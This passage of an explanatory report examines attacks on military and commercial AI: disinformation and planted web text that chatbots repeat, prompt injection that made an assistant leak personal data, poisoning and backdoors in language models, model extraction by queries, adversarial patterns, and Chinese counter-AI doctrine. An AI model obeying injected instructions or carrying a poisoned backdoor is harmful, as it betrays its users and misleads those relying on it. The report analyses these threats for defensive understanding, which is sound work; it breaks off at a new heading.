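Forged documents can spread in the same way. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a continuing Russian campaign, aimed mainly at European opinion, that includes fabricated records of Ukrainian war crimes and manipulated pictures of civilian casualties. Forgeries gain credibility when other outlets repeat them. Meier recounts how a Soviet operation planted a story in an Indian newspaper in 1983 claiming that the US Army had created AIDS. The story spread through newspapers in Africa and South America, gained support from a hoax paper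 by two East German biologists in 1986, and reached the American broadcaster CBS in 1987. A program that counted those reports as separate confirmations would have rated the claim more likely to be true each time it was repeated.

### Who was deceived in the Iran war?

During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a widely shared picture appeared to show an Israeli F-35 shot down in the desert. Fact-checkers at BBC Verify pointed out that the people around the aircraft were as large as the nearby vehicles.

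Far more such material appeared when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Within hours, generated pictures of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire had millions of views, according to The Cipher Brief's *Iran Is Building the Disinformation Architecture of the Future*. It adds that Israel's prime minister posted live video of his own hands to prove he was alive, and that the Pentagon responded to manipulated satellite imagery. Cyabra, a company that tracks false content online, counted 37,000 generated or manipulated items in the first week, with 145 million views. Mary O'Brien, a retired US Air Force intelligence general who advises the company, gave those figures in a talk reported in SC Media's *The Flip*.

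These accounts show that the fakes reached a large audience, but view counts do not show how many people believed them. The Cipher Brief article is an opinion piece and does not say what the satellite picture showed or whether any analyst accepted it. The Pentagon may have responded only to correct a public rumour. An analyst with access to the Navy's own reports could check within minutes whether an American carrier was on fire, but would find it much harder to check a fake picture of an Iranian depot.

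O'Brien's main concern is false public information that enters an organisation's analysis. Security software can confirm that nobody has changed a file since it arrived, but a file that was forged before it arrived passes that test. "Integrity means not altered. It has never meant true," she said. She did not criticise analysts for using public sources. In Kabul in 2014, a Twitter feed gave her the location of an explosion and early casualty estimates while official channels still had no information.

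Officials also worry that fakes will make people doubt genuine evidence. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. His own staff had made prank fakes that outsiders probably could not have told from real recordings. A military counter-intelligence official told the outlet that AI had made deception scalable and that every source would become increasingly suspect. Bradley also expects attacks in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, get into data and alter it.

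The officials who gave these warnings did not name a case in which a fake had misled an intelligence assessment, but such cases may be going unnoticed. A former State Department official told Defense One that the United States had dismantled several of the offices that tracked foreign influence, and that analysts elsewhere had become reluctant to raise the subject.

### Planted web text

Many chatbots answer questions by searching the web and writing from the pages they find. An opponent can therefore influence the answers without touching the training data, by publishing pages that the search will return. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, a large group of pro-Russian websites. It published more than 3.6 million stories in 2024, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites (cited in an opinion piece by Vinci, a former CIA officer,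 *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*).

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to promote it. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked directly to the network's articles. NewsGuard concluded that the network was successfully feeding propaganda into AI models.

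Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion later that year in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the source was unreliable. They attributed these references to data voids (gaps in the available sources) because they appeared mainly when a question concerned a narrow claim that reputable outlets had not covered. They found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models themselves.

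Part of the difference between 33% and 5% probably comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard selected claims from the network, and a third of its prompts were written as if by a propagandist. Those prompts are useful for testing a chatbot's safeguards, but they exaggerate how often an ordinary user would see false claims. The academic study has better evidence on the cause. If sheer volume had corrupted the models, the false claims should also have appeared on subjects with plenty of good reporting.

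But a data void does not rule out deliberate manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps, whether or not it aims at them. Intelligence analysts often ask about subjects with little reliable coverage, such as traffic at a minor port or the movements of one battalion. An opponent who knows that nobody else writes about the port may need only a few pages to fill the gap. Neither study tested an analyst's tools, which may search a restricted set of sources.

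### Prompt injection

Planted text usually contains a false claim that a model may repeat. Opponents can also use prompt injection, which means placing text in a document so that a language model reading it treats the text as an instruction. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates them. Developers train models to follow the user and ignore commands in the document, but this training is imperfect.

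ExecutiveGov describes experiments on commercial assistants in which such text made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. In another experiment, researchers used the same general method to take control of a smart home system. The attackers only had to get a document, image or message to an assistant that had access to something valuable. The models had no backdoor, and the attackers did not need the user's password.

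In an intelligence system, hostile instructions could arrive in a captured file, an intercepted email or a web page. If the model can only write summaries, the worst likely result is a misleading summary, perhaps one that leaves out a paragraph. If it can also search classified files, send messages or change entries on a shared map, the opponent may be able to steal or alter information. An analyst who opened the original might notice the instructions, but analysts use summaries to avoid opening every document.

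### Does more data make a system safer?

Armed forces combine many sources partly to protect themselves from errors in any one of them, but Bresnick and Probasco argue that this also increases the danger. AI systems that support decisions generally work better with more data, so their owners have a reason to mix secret military data with commercial and public material. Each added source gives an opponent another way to corrupt the data. AI also makes such attacks easier, since it can produce the forged documents and synthetic images. Bresnick and Probasco's example is a false report about a Chinese ship, which Ruberry (2026) also describes in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*. It is weak evidence for deliberate corruption because no deceiver has been identified.

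How much the danger grows depends on how a system combines its sources. Suppose it draws on ten independent sources, and an opponent has a 5% chance of corrupting each. The chance that at least one is corrupt is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A system that reports a launcher whenever any one source shows it is therefore much more exposed than a system with a single source, which the opponent has a 5% chance of corrupting. But if the system reports a launcher only when three particular sources agree, the opponent has to corrupt all three, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

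The second figure holds only if the sources are independent. If all three took their information from the same website, one false page would corrupt them all and the chance would return to 5%. Public sources are easy to mistake for independent ones, because websites copy one another and language models reword the copies. Requiring sources to agree also leads to more misses, since a real launcher may appear in only one of them. Bresnick and Probasco are right that extra data brings extra exposure, but adding an independent source can still make a system harder to deceive.

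### When corrupted data reaches civilians

Bresnick and Probasco also warn that a state that intends only to fool a targeting system may end up causing economic losses or harming civilians. Samuel White, a legal scholar, makes a similar argument in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026). Civilian and military organisations share and reuse the same datasets, so poisoned data rarely stays in one military system. Developers may also be unable to remove its effects from a model trained on it.

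Neither article documents poisoned training data spreading in this way, but something similar happens with false navigation signals. Armed forces transmit them to confuse drones and missiles, and civilian ships and aircraft receive them too. Gaur, in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, cites a UN research institute's estimate that such interference with civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024.

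The false positions then enter databases that other people trust. Alex Fielding, who runs the data company Privateer, describes one example in *Суда внезапно оказались под подозрением*, an article on the Russian news site Newsinfo. A tanker near Fujairah, in the United Arab Emirates, was suddenly recorded at Iran's Kharg Island. It had never gone to Iran, but the record prompted a sanctions check that froze its bank transactions for 45 days. This is only his account, and nothing in it suggests that anyone was trying to deceive the bank.

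### Has anyone poisoned a military system?

The routes differ greatly in the access they require.

| Route | What the opponent needs | Publicly known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a commercial language model | Web pages that the developer will collect, and a trigger in later input | Experiments |
| Poisoning a military detector | An insider, a compromised supplier, or control over what the sensors record | None |
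| Inserting a false image into a military sensor feed | A break-in to the sensor or network | None |
| Publishing a generated image or forged document | A public channel that the system reads | Many fakes, but no analyst known to have believed one |
| Planting web text | Websites, and preferably a subject with few other sources | Chatbots repeated the claims |
| Prompt injection | A document that the model will read, and a model with useful permissions | Experiments on commercial assistants |

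The methods that need the least access corrupt public data, which analysts have the most reason to distrust. Analysts give more weight to data from military sensors, but opponents would have to break in to alter it, so Zhang and colleagues are sceptical of that approach.

Hershkovitz calls data poisoning a practical method rather than a hypothetical vulnerability, and supports this with four cases. Two are the Pravda network and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to write offensive messages in 2016. The other two, on public datasets and on a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, were research demonstrations. None involved a military system, and the chapter on military risks describes what poisoning could do without naming an incident. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, likewise lists poisoning among failures that researchers have observed in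 experiments.

This silence is only weak evidence that no attack has succeeded. Neither an attacker nor a victim would want to publicise a working backdoor. Hershkovitz points out that a poisoned model may appear to suffer from ordinary drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. A false detection by a satellite system may also go uncorrected for months because nobody can visit the site to check. Governments are concerned enough to fund research on detecting backdoors.

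Attackers also cannot be sure that their attack will work. Someone who publishes 250 poisoned documents cannot tell which developers will collect them, whether a filter will remove them, or whether later training will erase the backdoor. Testing the trigger on a public chatbot might expose the trigger, and testing it on a classified system would require access the attacker lacks. A commander who relied on the orange tarpaulins would not know whether they worked until the launchers drove out.

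## How do opponents find and disable an AI capability?

Opponents can learn a lot about an AI system from public documents, captured equipment and how its owner reacts to decoys. Many of the attacks that researchers have measured also require sending the model inputs and reading its outputs, which opponents can rarely do with a military model. An opponent without that access may do better with ordinary decoys and jamming, or by attacking the data centres and communications that the model needs.

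### Learning that a system exists

Armed forces reveal much about their AI when they buy it. Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed thousands of public procurement requests that China's People's Liberation Army issued over three years. They found projects to track ships, find targets on land, at sea and in space, and make deepfakes, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* also describes tools that combine data from many sensors and software that advises on targeting.

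Foreign analysts can study American systems in the same way. Officials and contractors have disclosed how many people use Maven, how many data feeds it had in one command and what its users see on screen. However, a procurement request shows only what an army wants, and public descriptions seldom include a detector's threshold or training data.

Zhang and colleagues point out that developers tend to settle on similar methods for the same task, so an opponent who knows that a system recognises images can make a fair guess at the type of network inside it. The network's size, its training pictures and any processing of the image beforehand are much harder to guess.

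Captured equipment can supply such details. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service publicly listed the components of the V2U, a Russian drone that uses AI to find targets, and identified its computer as a commercial Nvidia module. If a drone carries its model on board, its captors may be able to copy the weights and prepare a white-box attack. Encryption makes this harder, and a system like Maven keeps its models on servers far from the front.

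An opponent can also provoke a reaction. During the Cold War, American aircraft flew along Soviet borders partly to make air-defence radars switch on, so that the crews could record the signals. An opponent facing an AI system can put out decoys and see which ones the other side attacks.

The results are hard to interpret. A strike on a decoy shows that the whole chain was fooled, including any person who approved the strike. If no strike comes, the detector may have missed the decoy, an analyst may have recognised it, or a commander may have been saving missiles. In small trials, chance can also produce a misleading difference. Suppose the enemy hits five of ten bare decoys and two of ten under netting. Even if netting had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 17% of the time, given seven hits in total.

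### Copying a model through its answers

An opponent who can send a model inputs and read its answers may be able to copy it, which researchers call model extraction. The simplest case is a model that adds up weighted measurements. Suppose a model scores vehicles by their length *l* and heat *h*:

*s* = *a* · *l* + *b* · *h* + *c*

The opponent knows the formula but not the numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. An input with both measurements at 0 returns *c*. Setting only *l* to 1 returns *a* + *c*, and setting only *h* to 1 returns *b* + *c*. If the three answers are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, then *c* is 0.1, *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2, and the opponent has the whole model. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues used equations like these to make near-perfect copies of simple models on commercial online services.

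A modern detector has millions of weights, so an attacker usually builds a substitute that gives similar outputs rather than an exact copy. The attacker sends inputs to the detector, records the outputs, trains a new model on the pairs and designs an attack on that model. Papernot and colleagues tried this in 2017 on an online service that recognised handwritten digits. They used 6,400 queries to build their substitute, and the service misclassified 84% of the images they designed with it.

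Copying part of a language model can also be cheap. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in fees, and estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. One layer is far from a working copy, and OpenAI changed its service to block the method. Imitating a whole model's abilities takes much more data. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

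Anyone with an account can query these services, but not a classified detector. An army that used ten decoys a day as queries would need 640 days to make 6,400, and the defender might have replaced the model by then. The army would also see only whether a strike followed, not the detector's label or score. Commercial language models are more exposed, because an opponent can practise on the public version of a model that an armed force has licensed, though the military version may have different instructions, filters and documents.

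### How much knowledge does an attacker need?

Zhang and colleagues measured how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. Their target was a small network that sorted everyday pictures into ten categories and was right 73% of the time. They tried to mislead it by slightly changing every pixel of the test images. Only one of their hypothetical attackers had the network's weights. The others had varying amounts of information about the network, which they used to build substitutes and calculate the changes on those.

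| What the attacker knew (Zhang and colleagues) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Weights, training data and network design | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Even the attacker with no inside knowledge cut the network's accuracy to 18%, close to the 10% expected from random guesses among ten categories. Blurring that attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor raised the network's accuracy only to 20%.

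Secrecy therefore did little to protect this network, but it made the attacker do more work. Without the original training data, the attacker had to collect and label a new set. That is easy with everyday photographs but much harder with images of launchers like those a foreign satellite would take. The attack was also digital, so it avoided the problems of printing, distance and light that weakened patterns outdoors. Zhang and colleagues caution that the figures would differ for other models and recommend that the Pentagon repeat the test on its own models.

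A defender who suspects that an opponent has stolen a model can switch to another. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this in which the defender splits the training data into three parts, trains a model on each and keeps two of the models in reserve. But models trained on a third of the data were only 10% to 12% accurate under a black-box attack, compared with 18% for a model trained on all of it.

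### Why a simpler countermeasure may be better

The RAND team's main objection to adversarial attacks is that an opponent can often get the same result with less effort. For example, the researchers took audio clips of 100 people speaking Mandarin, altered them in several ways, and ran them through a model that identifies speakers.

| Change to the recording (Zhang and colleagues) | Speaker correctly identified |
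|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Faint noise calculated to fool a model | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of times a second that a recorder measures the sound. Cutting it by only 10% significantly reduced accuracy, although a human listener would not notice the change. Making this change requires no knowledge of the model, whereas the calculated noise required full knowledge of a model.

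The comparison puts the calculated noise at some disadvantage, because it was designed to fool a different kind of model, a speech-to-text model. In digital tests against that kind, it worked every time. It made software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", while people heard the original words. But when the team sent clips over a real radio, static made even the unaltered ones too noisy for the software to transcribe. A newer method that only needs to query the model succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests through a loudspeaker, mostly in quiet rooms with the microphone close by.

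Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about radar. In simulation, placing one corner reflector at the centre of each vehicle lowered a detector's average precision from 57 to 32. After they retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its precision recovered to 56. The reflector also adds a bright spot that could prompt the defender to send a camera. An opponent with a transmitter that inserts false objects into the radar image can deceive analysts as well as software, and so gains little from a signal designed to fool only the AI.

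For cameras, the team estimates that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which surveillance aircraft might operate. Only a target that seldom moves could use a patch that large. They also calculate that, at 30 frames a second, a patch that worked in 99% of frames would still allow one correct detection every 3.3 seconds, enough for software to follow a vehicle. This assumes that failures are evenly spaced. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a real patch might work for a minute and then fail for several seconds, which would leave longer gaps in the track.

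The RAND study covers only attempts to hide something, not decoys designed to create false detections, and its authors expect new attacks to appear. Its results give reason to doubt that a calculated pattern will hide a vehicle, but they are much less informative about counter-AI as a whole.

### Chinese plans for counter-AI

Chinese military writers treat an enemy's AI as a set of targets. The clearest statement of this view is "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare" (title translated), an article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie published on 20 May 2025 in PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper. "Intelligentized warfare" is the Chinese term for warfare that relies on AI. According to a summary by Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) in *PLA Watch #5*, Kang and Li expect adversaries such as the United States to depend heavily on AI and call for ways to disrupt their algorithms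 and decisions.

*To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, a Defense One article by Peter Singer and Tye Graham (2025), reports that PLA Daily divides the enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power. PLA Daily argues that attacking all three at once is the most reliable way to defeat it.

Opponents can attack an AI system's data by feeding it junk, corrupting its training examples or changing what its sensors record. Coatings and transmitters can give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another, and even its engine vibration. Opponents can also attack the algorithms with inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses, for example by disturbing the "reward" signals that measure its success, so that it spends time on fruitless searches. Other Chinese commentary recommends manoeuvring in unexpected ways.

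Chinese writers divide attacks on computing power into "hard kill" and "soft kill". A hard kill is a physical strike or a cyberattack on data centres and links. A soft kill floods the area with electromagnetic noise and false signals, which tie up scarce computing power and delay decisions. Definitions vary somewhat, and a 2024 study by PLA researchers also counts backdoors and polluted data as soft kills.

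These articles show what Chinese officers discuss, but they are not binding doctrine. Even "intelligentized warfare" has no official definition in Chinese law or defence white papers, according to *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態* in the Japanese magazine Toyo Keizai.

### The exercise at Zhurihe

The most detailed report of counter-AI in practice comes from Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. During a night exercise, the Blue Force fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified as the Red Force's artillery, and the strike seemed to succeed. When Blue's guns began moving to avoid return fire, the referees stopped the exercise and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units. The Red commander explained that he had filled the range with decoy guns and with "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops.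 Blue had revealed its own positions by firing at them.

The exercise shows that the PLA practises deception against AI-assisted targeting, but it is weak evidence of what would happen in a war. Defense One does not report how many decoys Red used, what model Blue had or whether people checked its detections. Blue's crews might have fired at good decoys even without AI, and the referees decided which guns counted as destroyed. Since Red also belonged to the PLA, its commander may have known far more about Blue's sensors than he would about an American system.

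In August 2023 a Chinese air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills, so that pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 study proposed a way for underwater drones to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship.

### Teaching commanders to overrule their own AI

Chinese writers expect opponents to use the same methods against them. In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and that AI could amplify biases in its training data. It recommended adding deception to simulations and holding war games in which officers practise spotting and overriding bad advice. Instructors could then see when an officer had rejected a wrong answer and ask why. PLA Daily has also warned about AI that changes facts to suit its user's opinions, as Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

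The warnings have become more frequent. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, examines how PLA Daily writes about AI and command. He found that the number of articles affirming the commander's right to make the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

The officers may not be able to do this. Lim argues that political purges have removed many of the experienced commanders whom the newspaper calls irreplaceable. Those who remain may exaggerate their units' readiness out of fear, which would give the PLA's AI false data even without enemy interference. Sam Bresnick, one of the Georgetown researchers, told Military Times for *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) that PLA leaders value AI advice because most of their people lack battlefield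 experience. That inexperience could also make it harder for officers to recognise when the advice is wrong.

### What is for sale, and what has been demonstrated

Chinese companies sell products for each part of this plan. Huaqin Technology offers camouflage that reduces radar, infrared and visual signatures, and Yangzhou Spark sells nets, coatings, smoke generators and radar reflectors. JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Chengdu M&S Electronics lists equipment that generates false radar targets, and Balu Electronics sells communications-jamming simulators. Tencent Cloud, Qi'anxin and RealAI sell software that tests models against attack or guards their inputs and outputs.

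Most of the physical products would be useful even against an enemy without AI. Advertisements do not show how well a net or an inflatable radar works against a trained detector. The software is for defence, although Defense One notes that practice in testing models could also help the software's makers attack them.

| Target | Methods in Chinese writing | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Decoys, altered signatures, junk and poisoned data | Decoys in the Zhurihe exercise; no known poisoning of a military system |
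| Algorithms | Inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses | Laboratory experiments |
| Computing power | Strikes, cyberattacks and electronic saturation | Iranian strikes on commercial data centres; jamming in Ukraine, though usually aimed at radio links |

Nobody has publicly documented a Chinese attack of these kinds on another country's military AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Chinese experts also doubt China's readiness because of concerns about network security, communications in a major war, and weak standards for testing AI.

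### American, NATO and Russian thinking

American officials were discussing attacks on an enemy's AI years before the PLA Daily article. At a 2019 conference covered in Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Mike Kramer, who worked at the Pentagon on countering improvised threats, said his side was "attacking the autonomy, not just the platform". Another speaker described AI as a stack of layers, from computing power and data up to planning, and said the stack collapses if any layer fails.

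Official US documents are mostly about defending AI systems. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to work as expected against opponents who adapt. A taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST covers poisoning, model extraction and attacks that make a model misread its input, but it is written for people who protect AI. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece, urges the United States to create an attack doctrine that includes polluting language models and damaging computer hardware with radio-frequency weapons. A 2026 RAND study, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the United States develop AI tools to deceive an enemy's AI-enabled sensors.

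NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to protecting AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study done with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, identifies the same three targets as the Chinese writers. It adds that people are more vulnerable than any of the three, because they fall for phishing, have biases and may lose skills as they hand tasks to machines.

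Russian thinking is less clear from public sources. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares recent Chinese and Russian writing on military AI, but such writing does not establish official policy. Russia's armed forces already use two methods that can also hinder AI. They have a long tradition of *maskirovka*, which combines concealment, decoys and false information, and they use electronic warfare heavily in Ukraine.

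Counter-AI has no common official definition, and the definitions in use differ widely in scope. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* defines an "artificial intelligence attack" as manipulating a system to change its behaviour for a malicious purpose. Bombing a data centre would not fit that definition, but it is central to the Chinese one.

### Attacks on data centres and links

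Iran has attacked large data centres, although there is no public evidence that this disrupted military AI. In early March 2026, its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third data centre in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). AP described the disruption at the time as localised and limited.

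Amazon sites in both countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reports that some customers permanently lost data.

Bresnick and Probasco expect opponents to attack the data centres, networks and undersea cables behind military AI. Data centres are large and hard to hide, and the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres show that drones can reach them. AP's report on the strikes does not mention military AI. Amazon's customers include government departments, but that does not show that Maven or any other targeting system used these buildings. US forces used Maven heavily in the same war, and there is no sign of a long interruption.

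Whether a strike disables the AI depends on how much computing capacity survives. Amazon groups its data centres into zones, with at least three in each region, so that the other zones can take over if one fails. An IT professor told AP that losing a single centre would matter little, but that losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity for all the work. The zones in a region are all within about 100 kilometres of each other, and that separation protects better against a fire or a power cut than against a salvo of drones. A military user with copies of the system in another country could keep working if the links to that country survived.

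Links can fail without an attack. On 24 July 2025 a software fault shut down Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces rely on, for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said during the outage that the service was down along the entire front.

### Why deception is harder to notice

Users notice a broken link quickly because the video freezes, the map stops updating and the software reports an error. Engineers can also program the system to send a short signal every few seconds, and set an alarm to go off if one fails to arrive. A deceived model, however, continues to produce output in the usual form, so if it misses launchers in a valley, the analyst gets no error message.

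Zhang and colleagues estimate that engineers can develop a fix in days or weeks and install new software within hours. They give no estimate for discovering the attack, which depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people check the results. Suppose a detector rejects 10,000 images a day, ten of which show hidden launchers, and staff look at 20 rejected images chosen at random. Their chance of seeing at least one launcher on a given day is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. They would need about 50 days on average to find the first one, even if they recognised every launcher they saw.

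Some attacks on computing power and links are also hard to notice. Saturation may only slow a system down, as a busy day might. Users may not notice that a link has failed if their map keeps showing old positions.

An attacker can use a satellite photograph to confirm that a data centre has burned, but the defender then knows about the attack and can switch to a backup. A successful deception may last for months, though the attacker cannot be sure during that time that it is working. Combining physical attack with deception, as PLA Daily recommends, could help if losing a link left the defender with fewer sources to check a decoy against. It could also make the defender distrust everything that arrived that day.

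## What has been seen on the battlefield?

During the war in Ukraine, Russian crews have laid tyres on bombers, painted the outlines of aircraft on the ground and covered trucks in black and white stripes, apparently to confuse target-recognition software. Both armies also use decoys and false signals. Photographs leave little doubt that the crews did this, but nobody appears to have published data on how often any of these methods made a military AI system fail.

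### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023, satellite pictures of Engels-2, a Russian air base about 480 kilometres from the Ukrainian border, showed Tu-95 bombers with tyres spread over their wings and bodies. Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked the base many times. Later pictures showed other aircraft under tyres.

Some observers thought the tyres might physically protect the aircraft against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested they were meant to confuse cruise missiles that use image matching. Such a missile compares stored images of its target with the view from its camera. Tyres could make the comparison fail by breaking up the aircraft's outline and heat pattern. Ukraine had recently received British and French missiles with infrared cameras, which makes this explanation plausible, but the article said the tyres' effect was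 unknown.

A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned the tyres at a public discussion of AI. She said that when someone puts tyres on an aircraft's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treated her remark as official confirmation of the site's earlier explanation.

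Moore's remark supports a narrower conclusion. She called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" while arguing that soldiers should be able to label new pictures and have a model retrained without waiting months. She gave no test result and did not say that a missile had missed a bomber. Her example concerned a model used to find aircraft in pictures taken from above, which may work quite differently from a missile that compares its view with a stored image.

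As others repeated the claim, it grew from a general remark about computer vision into a report of success against a particular weapon. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) reports that Central Command officials confirmed that the tyres had confused Ukrainian cruise missiles.

Tyres placed on aircraft probably lower the scores of some detectors. They cover the wings, which help to identify an aircraft from above, and few training pictures would show aircraft covered in tyres. It is not known whether the tyres have saved any aircraft.

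### Painted aircraft and submarines

Russia has also painted the outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, near real bombers. At a naval base, at least one submarine outline appeared with a false version of the tower that rises from the hull. The War Zone thinks these were meant to draw missiles away from real targets. Russia repainted some Black Sea Fleet warships at about the same time, probably to disguise their shape.

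A painted outline is a cheap decoy, but it is flat, so it casts no shadow and barely reflects radar. It shows up in infrared only to the extent that the paint warms differently from the surrounding tarmac. The false tower on the submarine may have been meant to add some height. A simple image-matching program might still classify the outline as an aircraft, but an analyst who compared pictures from several days would notice that it never moved. None of the published accounts describes a missile or drone striking an outline by mistake.

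### The striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures began to circulate of Russian KamAZ and Ural military trucks with bold black-and-white patterns. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes at least two designs, one with roughly straight stripes like a zebra's and the other with swirling shapes like leaves. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres.

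Within days, the Russian website www1.ru linked the stripes to the Hornet, an American-made attack drone. Its article *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) describes them as a way to hide a truck's contours from the drone's optical systems, and Russian military bloggers said the same. The explanation is reasonable, since the Hornet was destroying Russian supply trucks far behind the front, but it isn't an official account of why crews painted the trucks or who ordered it.

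RFE/RL reports that the Hornet drone is made of polystyrene and costs about $6,000. The basic version can fly about 50 kilometres. In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov said that modified versions of the Hornet and similar drones could reach 250 kilometres and that their communication links included Starlink. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) described Hornets that flew along roads at a height of about 200 metres until they found a target.

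While the drone searches, the software can recognise types of vehicle and flag them. Once the operator has chosen a vehicle, the software can steer the drone through the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Azov officer said that the drone could find and attack a target alone, but that his unit's policy was to leave the decision to the operator.

The people who painted the trucks probably knew little about the model they were trying to fool. Shumlianskyi (2026) notes in *American Hornet* that the manufacturer does not publish even the drone's general specifications. Russian forces had collected a good deal of wreckage and taken one Hornet apart, but Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that they did not obtain the software. Without the software, they could not have calculated a pattern to fool the real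 detector or tested their stripes on it.

### Could the paint work?

Two specialists told RFE/RL that it could, at least for a while. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said patterns missing from a drone's training data would certainly affect its detector. A model trained on Russian trucks might, for example, rely partly on their dark green paint. He added that developers keep military detectors narrow so that a model trained on military buses does not also report school buses. A narrow detector is more likely to miss a military truck that looks unusual.

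Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, described the stripes as a deliberate distribution shift. He expected any one design to work only for a short time, because Ukraine could retrain its models on pictures of striped trucks, although Russia could then change the paint.

The argument rests on striped vehicles being missing from the training pictures, as a truck painted with large pink spots would also be. It does not require the stripes to work as they did on ships in the First World War. Ukrainian analysts cited by UNIAN are right that the comparison with ships is weak. They objected that naval dazzle was effective only for large ships at long range, and that machine vision works on different principles.

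The size of the effect is harder to predict. Random patterns did little to hide cars in the simulated overhead images described earlier, and stripes also leave a truck's shape and shadow unchanged. But stripes are broad enough to be seen from 200 metres, unlike the fine detail of many calculated patches.

Newdick suggests that the paint is meant to help a truck escape notice during the search, rather than shake off a drone that is already attacking. The paint would have the best chance of working during the search, because an operator who supervises several drones and relies on software to point out trucks may not see one that the software misses. Once the operator has selected a truck, the stripes may make little difference, and their strong contrast might even make the truck easier for software to follow.

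### Objections to the paint

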